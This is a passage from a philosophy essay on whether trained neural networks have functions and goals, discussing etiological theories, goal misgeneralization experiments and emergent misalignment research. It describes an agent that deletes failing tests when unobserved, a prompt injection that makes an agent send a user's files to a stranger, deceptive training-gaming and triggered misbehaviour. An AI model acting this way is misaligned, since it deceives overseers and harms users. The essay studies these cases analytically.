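But causal-role functions give no standard of malfunction. A part has such a function only if it can contribute in that way, so a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping and isn't failing at it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders reply that biology doesn't need the notion of malfunction, and others that a malfunctioning part is a statistically unusual one. The second reply has trouble with the mating display that usually fails, because failure is statistically normal for it.

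Defining function by causal role also brings back the observer's choice, because a part's function then depends on which activity we want to explain. Clouds have the function of making rain in an account of how soil stays moist, and even the heart's noise would have a function in an account of how doctors detect a leaking valve. Causal-role functions are useful for explaining how a system works, but they don't supply a purpose that is independent of the observer's choice.

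### Whether functions are causes or effects

*Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) raises four objections to selected-effects theories. Two apply only to loose versions that count any inherited effect as a function. Those versions would give the redness of heart muscle a function, because animals inherit it along with the pumping. Neander's definition excludes the redness because it never caused selection to favour anything.

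The third objection is that natural selection does no physical work. It is a passive filter, and it can only filter what organisms have already built and used. A heart has to pump, which uses energy, before selection can preserve it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon conclude that selection presupposes functions and so can't create them. Their fourth objection is that the theory leads to an infinite regress, in which each heart gets its function from an earlier heart that already had one.

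The regress objection seems mistaken, because the theory requires only that earlier hearts pumped, not that pumping was already their function. The first primitive heart could have pumped usefully without having a function, and hearts descended from it could have acquired one. An odd consequence is that a helpful new mutation has no function in the first animal to carry it.

The objection that selected functions lack the relevant causal power is harder to dismiss. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, accepts it but argues that selected functions still help physiologists explain how bodies and brains operate. That may be enough for biology, where it is useful to know how a healthy organ works before studying a diseased one. The limitation matters more for predicting behaviour, because what a heart or any other system does next depends on its present structure and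 surroundings rather than its history.

### Having a function without pursuing a goal

The heart clearly has a function, but it doesn't pursue a goal. Outside the body, it can keep beating for a while with no blood to pump. Its rate does respond to the body's demands, which made this case less certain than the key, but much of that response comes from a larger system. Sensors in the arteries detect blood pressure, and the brain responds by speeding up or slowing down the heart through nerves. Like a thermostat that controls a boiler, this system that controls the heart is a little goal-directed.

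A key also has a function without pursuing a goal. A locksmith copies a key because the original opened the door, which fits Millikan's definition almost literally. That history gives the copy the function of opening the door, even if it is badly cut and won't turn.

A defender of the theory could answer that behaviour also has functions, and that pursuit is behaviour with the right function. Millikan takes roughly this view. She says that we classify actions such as stalking and fleeing by their purposes rather than their results. This correctly counts a cat as stalking a bird even if it misses. But suppose a bird performs exactly the same courtship display whether or not another bird is watching. The display still has the function of attracting a mate, though the bird does not adjust it to that end. So we can know what a behaviour is for without knowing whether the animal would change it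 to get the result.

A trait's selection history also doesn't measure how strongly an animal pursues a goal. The legs of a mouse that gets the cheese eight times in ten have the same functions as those of a paralysed mouse that never gets it. Garson notes that functions can come in degrees through populations, whose members can be more or less closely connected. But that would measure how much the mouse's ancestors affected one another, not how strongly the mouse pursues cheese.

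Millikan objects to treating purpose as a matter of degree. If purpose depends on a tendency to succeed, she argues, somebody has to decide how strong the tendency must be, and any line they draw will be arbitrary. This objection works against a yes-or-no definition based on tendencies, but a measure doesn't need such a line, just as a thermometer can measure temperature without a definition of "hot".

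One system can also have several functions that conflict. On Garson's theory, the brain's reward system may have an evolved function of pursuing food and sex, and a function acquired through learning of pursuing cocaine instead. Garson considers this an interesting consequence, not a problem, and he may be right as far as a theory of function goes. But predicting which of these a person will pursue tonight requires knowing how strong each tendency is now.

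Selection history may still help to decide how to test for pursuit. A mouse tends to escape from cats, but not under water, without oxygen or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, so anyone who measures that tendency has to specify the conditions. Millikan argues against using average conditions. If somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space, average conditions would be those of outer space, and the remaining mouse's main tendency under them would be to explode. She also rejects the best conditions for survival, because they would include no cats. She concludes that normal conditions must be something like those in which the mouse's ancestors benefited from behaving as they did. This standard is sensible for judging whether a mouse is healthy, but it is less useful to the developers of an AI system, who often most need to know what the system will do in new conditions.

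### What pursuit adds

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, list conditions for behaviour to be goal-directed. The agent has to start the behaviour in relation to the goal, and compensate for disturbances or switch to other means if something blocks the way. It should stop when it succeeds, which frees it for other goals, and if it fails it should try again, adjust its method, or give up in a way that fits its other goals. In their example, someone at a party who wants ginger ale tries the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and finally a café, where they find some and stop searching.

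Returning to the same state after a disturbance isn't enough. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom whichever way we push it. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if every state in which a system settles were a goal, no system could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. These conditions separate several of the test cases. The key meets none of them, and the thermostat compensates for disturbances but has no alternative means. The language model that fetched keys for locked doors comes closer to meeting them.

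The conditions alone don't determine whose goal the behaviour serves. For that, Barandiaran and Rama rely on self-maintenance instead of natural selection. The heart's function is to pump because the rest of the body needs pumping to keep itself going, and the heart in turn depends on the rest of the body. This explains malfunction without referring to the heart's history, since the body needs a certain rate of pumping at any given moment. In their view, goals ultimately serve to maintain an agent's whole web of habits. On this view, as on López-Díaz and Gershenson's proposal, current neural networks seem to have no goals of their own. But we can still test whether a system compensates, persists and finds other means without requiring that it maintain itself.

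Unlike Barandiaran and Rama's conditions, García-Valdecasas and Deacon's theory of function provides an amount. It identifies a function with the work that an organism does, moment by moment, against its tendency to break down. This work has a direction and a size, and researchers could in principle measure its size as energy used over time, such as the energy a mammal uses to keep warm. But the amount of work doesn't measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. A draughty house needs more fuel than a well-insulated one to stay at the same temperature, but its thermostat is no more goal-directed.

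## Whether training gives a neural network functions

A trained neural network has a history too, and an etiological account could use it to identify what the network is for. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a process selected something for one of its effects, that effect is its function.
2. Training selects a network's weights for certain effects, such as accurate predictions.
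3. A trained network therefore has functions.

Premise 1 is the core of selected-effects theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these theories usually accept "some other similar process" as well as natural selection, so the dispute is over whether training is similar enough. Philosophers haven't settled this. Whether AI models undergo selection "in the proper sense" was still a question at the University of Copenhagen's *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems* in November 2026.

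Goldstein and Levinstein defend premise 2 in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They argue that training tends to retain weight configurations that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection tends to retain traits that increase fitness. They admit that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights toward lower loss. But they think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes optimise something and so give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it.

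### One set of weights, no rivals

A more serious difference is that gradient descent does not select among competing variants. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, currently 1, and its loss is (*w* − 3)². The slope of the loss at that point is −4, so increasing *w* will reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm changes *w* to 1.4, then to 1.72, and so on towards 3. It replaces each value with the next without comparing the two. An evolutionary method would also end up near 3, but it would do so by creating, say, ten networks with slightly different weights, discarding the worst, and making varied copies of the best.

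*Learning and Selection* (2008) adapts a definition by David Hull and colleagues, according to which selection requires repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with an environment. A copy must owe its existence to the original, share properties with it, and have some of those properties because the original had them. Successive settings of a network's weights meet these conditions for copying, so they might count as a lineage. But each generation has only one member, so there are no alternatives to select between.

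The fact that gradient descent optimises something isn't enough to show that training gives a neural network functions. A ball sinking through syrup to the bottom of a bowl follows almost the same rule, with height in place of loss, and nobody thinks that reaching the bottom is the ball's function.

Neural networks can literally be selected over rivals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks evolved through an open-ended search with networks trained by gradient descent to produce the same image. Their outputs were identical, but their internal representations were very different. If a network has a function only when it was selected over rivals, then only the evolved network has the function of producing the image. The internal differences may well affect how easily each network can learn something new, but researchers can study those differences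 without knowing which network had rivals.

### What might compete during training

According to *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), the missing variation lies inside the network. A large network starts with many random weights, and training stabilises the configurations that work best. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment that gives this picture some support. A network learning a kind of clock arithmetic first memorised the answers, then developed a general method of calculating them, and finally lost the parts that had done the memorising.

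Such parts may compete for a common resource, as Garson's theory requires. Suppose two parts of a network contribute *a* and *b* to an output *a* + *b*, and the correct output is 1. Training changes each part in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − *a* − *b*. If one part already contributes 0.9, little error is left to train the other. Many developers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so the weights of parts that don't help tend to shrink toward zero.

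However, the members of this population are hard to identify, because one unit can take part in several computations. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff sees a similar difficulty in conditioning, where the hardest part would be to show that selection acts within a clearly defined population. Even if the parts of a network have functions, as hearts do, these functions aren't yet goals of the whole network.

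Action tendencies are a better candidate. A pigeon in a box pecks at various objects, sometimes happens to peck a button that delivers food, and over time pecks the button more often. *Learning and Selection* accepts that this learning seems to fit the definition of selection, because pecks vary, have different results and recur at different rates. Reinforcement learning often works in the same way. A maze agent tries different moves, and rewards make some of them more likely. The agent can make only one move at a time, so each tendency takes opportunities from the others, which plausibly meets Garson's condition about common resources. Learning to predict existing text is different, because the training data supply the right next word and the network doesn't have to try out alternatives.

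Developers also choose between whole networks. They train several versions with different settings, save copies called checkpoints along the way, and keep those that do best on tests. The candidates vary and compete for storage and computing time, so they seem to meet Garson's conditions. *Learning and Selection* would classify a single such choice as sorting, which doesn't confer functions. The process counts as selection only if developers repeatedly make varied copies of the networks they keep.

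This kind of choice also explains very little of a network's organisation. The best of 1,024 candidates is typically in about the top thousandth of what the training method produces, so choosing it accounts for about 10 bits of functional information. The upper bound for behaving like Pythia 31M was 1.2 billion bits, so nearly all of the organisation must come from gradient descent.

Finally, models compete for users. Companies keep running popular models and retire others, so the effects that make a model popular could become its functions. These effects might include accurate answers, flattery or a low price. This competition also seems to meet Garson's conditions, since models share a limited supply of customers and chips. But a new model has no record with users on the day of its release, unless it counts as a descendant of an earlier one.

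In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) find it unclear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection. They think one could argue that AI systems undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do, given how many design choices go into them. But they doubt that selection is necessary, because learning alone may be enough.

### Stabilisation by feedback

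*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of function to language models. Shea looks for whatever stabilised a system's dispositions, which may be natural selection, a contribution to the system's own persistence, or learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that leads to it.

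Learning from feedback doesn't require rivals, so ordinary gradient descent qualifies, because the loss is its feedback. Competing parts and rewarded actions qualify for the same reason. Checkpoints and commercial models qualify through persistence, because people keep them for their performance. The ball in syrup doesn't learn from feedback, because nothing assesses where it has rolled and changes how it rolls next time.

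The idea may still be too broad. A river deepens its channel by flowing through it, and the deeper channel then carries more water. Carrying water therefore reinforces the channel's disposition to carry water. Yet few people would say a channel has failed at its task when it silts up. A defender of the idea needs a further condition to exclude the river.

For language models, the account implies that different stages of training give different functions. Suppose Poland moves its capital, but nearly all existing text still names Warsaw. A model trained only to predict text succeeds if it continues to answer "Warsaw", because training stabilised its tendency to produce probable words. Many models are then trained using rewards from a second network, which has learned to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of answers. Williams argues that this stage stabilises appropriate answers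 because they are appropriate, so "Warsaw" would be a failure for such a model. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly conclude that it can acquire the function of producing factually correct statements, which it performs by predicting words.

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) questions whether training is genuine learning, or at least the kind that can ground functions, and whether it responds to facts about the world or only to what people believe about it. The second doubt seems well founded for human feedback, which depends directly on reviewers' approval and only indirectly on the truth. If most reviewers share a misconception, they will reward a model for repeating it.

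Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that etiological theories of meaning earned their credibility by explaining animals that feed and flee, and lose it when applied to systems selected for linguistic adequacy. This objection concerns meaning and is weaker against functions in general. A maze agent's rewards, for example, depend on where it goes rather than what it writes.

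### Why reinforcement learning might be special

Even if all training gives networks functions, it may not give all of them goals. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a system can have a goal only if it has a particular kind of history, which reinforcement learning provides and supervised learning doesn't.

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. On this theory, a system acts if an internal state causes its behaviour and the system learned that behaviour partly because the state is correlated with something in its surroundings. For example, a bird may learn to eat red pellets because something in its visual system responds to them. But AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also meets these conditions. It learns to answer "panda" when its activations have a pattern correlated with pandas, though it doesn't seem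 to pursue any goal. Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak.

AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour, which means producing an output because it helps to bring about something later. Its outputs don't affect which image comes next, and its training gives it the correct answer to each image separately. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, receives only the screen and changes in the score. It has to learn that a move that doesn't raise the score now may make a high score possible later.

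DQN does this by estimating Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move, it adjusts its estimate in the direction of the error:

R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here R is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a mouse at a junction can eat a crumb worth 2, which ends the run, or enter a corridor that leads to cheese worth 10. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment removes the whole error. When the mouse first gets the cheese, its estimate for the last step in the corridor rises to 10. The next time it enters the corridor, its estimate for entering rises to 0.9 × 10, or 9. From then on it chooses the corridor over the crumb, because 9 is more than 2.

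On Butlin's account, a network that only predicts text would have a function but no goal, which agrees with the ordinary judgement. Its training scores every prediction against text that somebody has already written, so it never rewards a word for making later words easier to predict, even though each word becomes part of the network's later input when it writes.

However, systems with different training histories can behave in the same way. Suppose we use supervised learning to train a second network to copy the mouse's move in every situation. It will also pass up the crumb and head for the cheese, but it was never rewarded for doing so. Butlin's condition seems to imply that the copy has no goal, although we would predict its behaviour in the same way as the mouse's. A defender could answer that the first mouse's rewards still shaped the copy's moves. But then supervised learning can pass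 on goals, and a language model might pick some up from text written by people pursuing their own.

### Functions from design and use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes to explain an AI system's functions without appealing to its training history. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. For example, a chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only taught it to predict text.

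Iwan Williams probably wrote the unsigned abstract. The University of Copenhagen programme included his talk "Doing without historical functions in representational explanations of AI", and Williams (2025), a seminar announcement in *Innehållsbestämning för AI-representationer*, gives much the same argument. If he did write the abstract, he now questions the historical standard of success that he used in his work on Shea.

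Engineers don't design the parts of a neural network individually, so the proposal has to explain how those parts get their functions. According to the abstract, Hurshman argued in *Synthese* in 2024 that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how they work. The abstract's answer is that a part gets its function from what it contributes to the system's purpose. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of these structures, but on this view forming them was still the minerals' function.

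The example is a good reply to Hurshman, but it doesn't favour deployment functions over etiological ones. Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe because earlier concrete had lasted, so forming the plates may also have been a selected effect. The stronger argument for deployment functions is that engineers usually want to know why a system succeeds or fails at its present job. Deployment functions, like etiological functions but unlike Cummins's causal roles, also allow a part to malfunction.

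A system that works against its deployers is a harder test for the theory. Suppose a company deploys an agent to fix bugs, but the agent deletes the failing tests instead whenever nobody is checking. One part of its network detects whether anybody is checking. The agent's deployment function is to fix bugs. The detector doesn't help with that, so it has no deployment function, even though it works perfectly and explains what the agent does. The theory also counts the deletions as a malfunction, as it would a crash. That is reasonable from the company's point of view, but unlike a crash, the deletions may be organised to bring something about.

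An etiological account does better if deleting tests earned rewards during training, because the detector then has the function of helping the agent delete them unobserved. If the habit arose by accident, neither account gives the detector a function. If the company sold the agent to a saboteur who wanted the tests deleted, the detector would gain a deployment function without any change in the network.

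### The network that nobody trained

The network whose weights came from a random-number generator has no training history, so on Garson's, Millikan's and Shea's accounts it has no functions when it first appears. On Butlin's account, it has no goals either. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* notes that a language model's purposes can be traced back through gradient descent to the people who designed the algorithm, and from them to evolution, but says a theory of meaning doesn't need to include this chain. A random-number generator also has human designers, but they didn't design it to produce this network.

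Two-weight mouse networks with identical weights can differ in function because of a small difference in their history. Suppose three such networks always steer the mouse to the cheese. Gradient descent produced one, a programmer generated a hundred random networks and kept one that worked, and the third came from a single lucky draw that nobody checked. If functions require rivals, only the programmer's network has the function of finding cheese. If feedback is enough, the trained network has it too. The lucky network has no function on either view, but it could acquire one if people tried it and kept it because it worked. On the deployment account, all three would have the function as soon as somebody used them to find cheese.

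These verdicts may be acceptable for a theory of function, but they don't help predict behaviour, which is the same in all three networks.

### A goal that arrives in a prompt

The other hard case is an agent that gets its goal from a prompt. Training did not select the model for reaching the particular square that the prompt names, and the model may have been doing an unrelated task a minute earlier. Millikan's theory includes an account of new functions of this kind, which Roloff defends.

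Some functions are relational. Suppose a chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. On a green leaf, the skin then has the "adapted" function of turning green, even if no earlier chameleon ever sat on a leaf of exactly that shade. The green colour has the "derived" function of hiding the chameleon from predators. Similarly, the mechanism that produces bees' dances has the function of making a dance that corresponds to the location of nectar and so sends other bees there. If the nectar is to the south-east, the dance has the derived function of sending bees south-east, even if no bee has ever flown to that spot before.

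The can opener built on a new principle likewise gets its function from its inventor's intention. In each case, the producer must have made the product in roughly the way such producers did when they succeeded in the past.

Suppose training rewarded a language model for carrying out instructions, giving it the relational function of following the instructions in its prompt. If the prompt names a square, the model has the adapted function of going to that square, and the activations that the prompt produces have the derived function of guiding it there. Millikan's theory can therefore cover a goal that was only just stated, even one that never came up in training. It also gives a standard for mistakes, by which collecting a useless key along the way is a mistake because it doesn't serve the derived function.

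This works only if the training conferred the relational function. Roloff points out that without a relational function there is no adapted function. A model trained only to predict text would have the function of continuing whatever text it receives. A prompt about reaching a square would then give it the function of writing a likely continuation, whether or not that continuation reached the square.

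It can also be unclear which instruction gives the activations their function. Suppose the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, and it obeys. Roloff discusses a similar case, in which a drug triggers the brain's reward signal without any real reward and so strengthens the behaviour of taking the drug. He argues that the strengthened synapses still have derived functions, because Millikan requires only that their production approximate the normal process "in some undefined degree". By that reasoning, the activations that the hidden instruction produces might have the function of getting the files sent. But if training selected the model for obeying its user, they might be a failed attempt at serving the user. Millikan doesn't specify how closely their production must approximate the normal process for them to have a derived function.

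Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a prompt can also give a language model a function, which lasts only until the run ends. A model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, such as matching colour words to numerical colour codes, and they cite evidence that this learning is equivalent to a kind of gradient descent, although the weights stay the same. Their argument fits prompts that contain worked examples better than it fits the grid agent's prompt, which only names the target. An instruction may change what the model does next without any feedback having stabilised the new behaviour.

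On the deployment account, the user's intention to send the agent to the square is enough to make the square the agent's target. Millikan's account can also identify the square as the target, but neither account measures how strongly the agent pursues it.

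## Whether the function selected in training is the goal pursued

Training may give networks functions whether or not it is strictly a kind of selection. Even if it does, we still have to work out which function a particular network has, because behaviour that earns rewards usually fits more than one description. Philosophers of biology have argued about the same problem for more than thirty years, mostly using the example of a frog.

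### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether natural selection favoured this response for catching flies or for catching small dark things. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that in the frog's habitat all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small dark things, so the frog's evolutionary history seems to leave the function open. A frog that snaps at a rolling pellet has made a mistake if the response is for catching flies, but not if it is for catching small dark things. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, this problem has done much to convince people that explaining meaning by appeal to natural selection might fail.

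The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that excluding side effects, such as the heart's thumping, doesn't settle the frog's case. Frogs got their food by detecting small dark things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped the trait spread. In another of its examples, a change in antelopes' haemoglobin let them absorb more oxygen and so climb to higher ground, where richer pasture made them healthier. Selection favoured the change because of each of these effects.

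Philosophers disagree about which link matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys their answers, which concern what the signal in the frog's brain represents. Millikan says it represents food, because the tongue-flicking helped the frog's ancestors only when food was in front of them. Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system doesn't respond to nutritional value and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. Nicholas Agar combines the two answers into "small, dark, moving frog food", while Manolo Martínez prefers "fly", because being a fly explains why these properties occur together. Daniel Dennett thinks the indeterminacy is harmless.

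David Papineau's theory is closer to the question of goals, because it starts from desires. He holds that the content of a desire is the effect for which past selection favoured it. The antelope problem also arises here, since a desire for food leads to eating, then to absorbing nutrients, then to survival. Papineau takes the content to be the most immediate effect at the lowest level of analysis that still treats the desire as a single part. His critics doubt that this fully solves the problem.

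Paul Pietroski imagined a colour-blind species, the kimu, in which a mutation let some animals detect red, which they enjoyed. These kimu began to climb the nearest hill every morning to see something red, and so avoided the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection favoured the mutation only because it kept the kimu away from the snorf. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the brain state that red things cause in the kimu means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But if somebody plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk straight to it. Neander's theory, on which the state represents red, fits this behaviour much better.

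### The coin and the right-hand wall

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent somewhat like a kimu to play a computer game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points available. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes. For the test, they put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

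*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a repeat of the experiment. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. This is weak evidence that it pursued the coin, because agents often touch the coin in passing, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent of levels. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the whole difference.

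The wall was another possible goal, because the agent had always finished next to it. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. However, the agent also had a critic, a component that learns to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The same rewards had therefore trained one component to move the agent right and another to assign a high value to the wall.

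In another of their games, training seemed to make an agent pursue a means to reward as an end in itself. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

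More varied training can help separate the possible goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But agents can keep pursuing an imperfect substitute even when doing so sometimes loses them reward. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with cheese placed somewhere in a region around the top right-hand corner. Although going to the corner no longer guaranteed finding the cheese, the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

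### Two ways to name the function

Calling the CoinRun agent's failure to get the coin a malfunction doesn't identify the goal that the agent pursues. Its designers meant to reward getting the coin, so we could say that this was its function, which resembles Millikan's answer about the frog. An agent that runs past the coin is then malfunctioning, like a heart that can't pump. That is a fair complaint from the designers' point of view, but "not getting the coin" describes an agent that stands still just as well as one that skilfully makes its way to the far end of the level.

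Alternatively, we could say the function was whatever in fact earned the reward. But going right, reaching the wall and getting the coin were all steps in one causal sequence, like the changes that helped the antelopes. We therefore can't tell from the training history which of the three was the function, although the results on the test levels clearly favour one.

Neander's approach suggests a way out of this dilemma. The agent's moves hardly depended on where the coin was, and training can't have reinforced a sensitivity to the coin that the agent never had, so its function must have been to go right. This is the correct goal, and I see no reason why a defender of etiological functions couldn't give this answer. But we learned that the agent was insensitive to the coin by moving the coin and watching what the agent did. After that experiment we already know the goal, and the agent's training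 history explains only how it came to have that goal.

The same verdict applies to the maze agent that trained on yellow lines and then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. If its function was to reach yellow lines, every trip to the gem was a failure. If its function was to do whatever earned the reward, "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" fit equally well. We can still correctly say, as we ordinarily would, that the agent has a goal, and the best description of that goal is reaching yellow things. The evidence is what it chose when it had to pick between the colour and the shape it had trained on. We could not have predicted that choice from its selected effects alone.

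### Predicting goals from training

If the rewards are consistent with several goals, something else must determine which one a network acquires. Brown and Young studied this with agents that saw pictures of 8 × 8 mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the twelve combinations of three colours and four shapes, then gave copies of these agents a second stage of training on a red or black object. This produced 108 agents that had seen no objects in the mazes except their goals. They trained another 190 with a worthless second object in some or all of the mazes, for a total of 298.

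The 276 test pairs came from 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. Every agent did 100 runs with each pair, and a run ended after 200 steps if the agent had reached neither object.

The scores that Brown and Young fitted to each agent's choices use the Elo system, which also ranks chess players. If V is an object's score, the probability of choosing object A over object B is:

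P = 1 / (1 + 10^((V(B) − V(A))/400))

An object with a 200-point lead should therefore win about 76 per cent of the time. No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores correctly predicted 89.73 per cent of new pairs, which shows that the agents' choices were largely consistent. This average covers agents trained with and without the worthless objects and excludes near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

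Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But whether shape or colour mattered more depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred colour to shape. The rewards can't explain this difference between the experiments, because colour and shape always went together in both. It presumably comes from the networks or the images they were given.

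Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. Earlier preferences could block new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. All three agents were last rewarded for the red cross. If only recent selection counts, as in the case of the emu's wings, seeking blue diamonds is no longer a function of the agent first trained on them. But that agent still goes to blue diamonds, whereas the emu doesn't fly.

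### How the prediction works

Brown and Young's method, which they call latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from its training sequence. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the network with a list of ten numbers, *w*, as many as there are colours and shapes. The value of an object is:

V = φ · S*w*

Here φ is a list of 0s and 1s that marks the object's colour and shape. S is a table of how readily agents learn to value each feature and how much learning about one feature carries over to others. This V is on a different scale from the Elo scores. If the maze contains only one object, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is e^V/(1 + e^V).

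The method then simulates the training in stages. In each stage, it changes *w* in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach the current goal, and the steps shrink as the goal's value approaches a limit. Each later stage starts from the values the previous one produced, so old preferences can persist. Brown and Young fitted S and two other settings, 57 numbers in total, to the behaviour of all 298 agents at once.

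Suppose all values start at zero and training on a red cross continues until its value reaches the limit. Their fitted numbers then give a blue cross 63 per cent of the red cross's value and a red diamond 29 per cent. Training rewarded redness and being a cross equally, so the difference comes entirely from S.

The method predicted the favourite in 87.71 per cent of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training did so in 77.28 per cent. When Brown and Young ignored the runs in which an agent reached neither object, the figures fell to 79.03 and 71.69 per cent. They had fitted the method to these same data, but it did almost as well on training sequences that they had held back. When they fitted it only to one-stage agents, its error on two-stage agents was about half that of a uniform guess. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered accuracy only from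 87.71 to 87.10 per cent.

This is good evidence that a network's history helps to predict its goals, at least in small mazes. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training algorithm, trained each agent from a single random start, and never used more than two stages. But the predictions also depended on S, which describes the learning biases of this type of network and which Brown and Young had to estimate from how agents behaved in tests. An etiological account that appealed only to selected effects, here the effects that earned rewards, would omit S and so leave out part of what determines the goal.

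### Several motives that training rewards equally

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion about more capable systems. Its basic principle is that a pattern inside an AI gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. The essay defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. The term is only a way to predict what the AI does, and doesn't imply that any part of the network looks like a desire.

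Suppose a company trains a coding agent with rewards for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that grades its work. An agent that wants reward for its own sake will do well. So will an agent that wants to fill the distant future with paperclips, if it understands that it must score well now to have any influence later. An agent with several narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, could do as well. The essay sums this up as "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". The three agents might still behave very differently in use.

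The essay compares selection to evidence that updates a prior probability. The motives a network ends up with depend on how well each does in training and how likely the network was to develop it in the first place. Motives may be more likely to develop if they are simple, need less reasoning, or resemble those in the text the model first learned from. Training also can't reinforce behaviour that never occurs. The essay suggests that many current models finish training without some forms of cheating that would have earned rewards, because they never tried them. These are plausible arguments rather than measurements, and nobody has an equivalent of Brown and Young's S for a large language model.

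### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

Language models can also acquire tendencies that nobody selected for. Betley, Tan and colleagues described the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which the assistant responded to a request for code with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions.

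As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. This copy gave almost no misaligned answers. Both models had learned to produce the same code, so the code alone can't explain the difference between them. One plausible explanation is that the first model became more inclined to act as a malicious character would, because such a character would give people flawed code without telling them. On an etiological account, its hostile answers would then be a side effect, like the heart's thumping, of something that training did favour. Most of these tests recorded the model's answers to questions, so they are weaker evidence of a goal than the CoinRun agent's behaviour.

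The finding has held up. *Nature* published a version in January 2026 that reported misaligned answers in up to 50 per cent of cases for some models. Brown and Young cite it as one reason it is important to understand how a sequence of training stages shapes an AI's behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that similar misbehaviour can develop when a model learns to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning companies use for their products. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported in 2026 that common remedies can leave a model that seems well behaved until something in its input triggers the old behaviour.

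## Measures based on behaviour and the intentional stance

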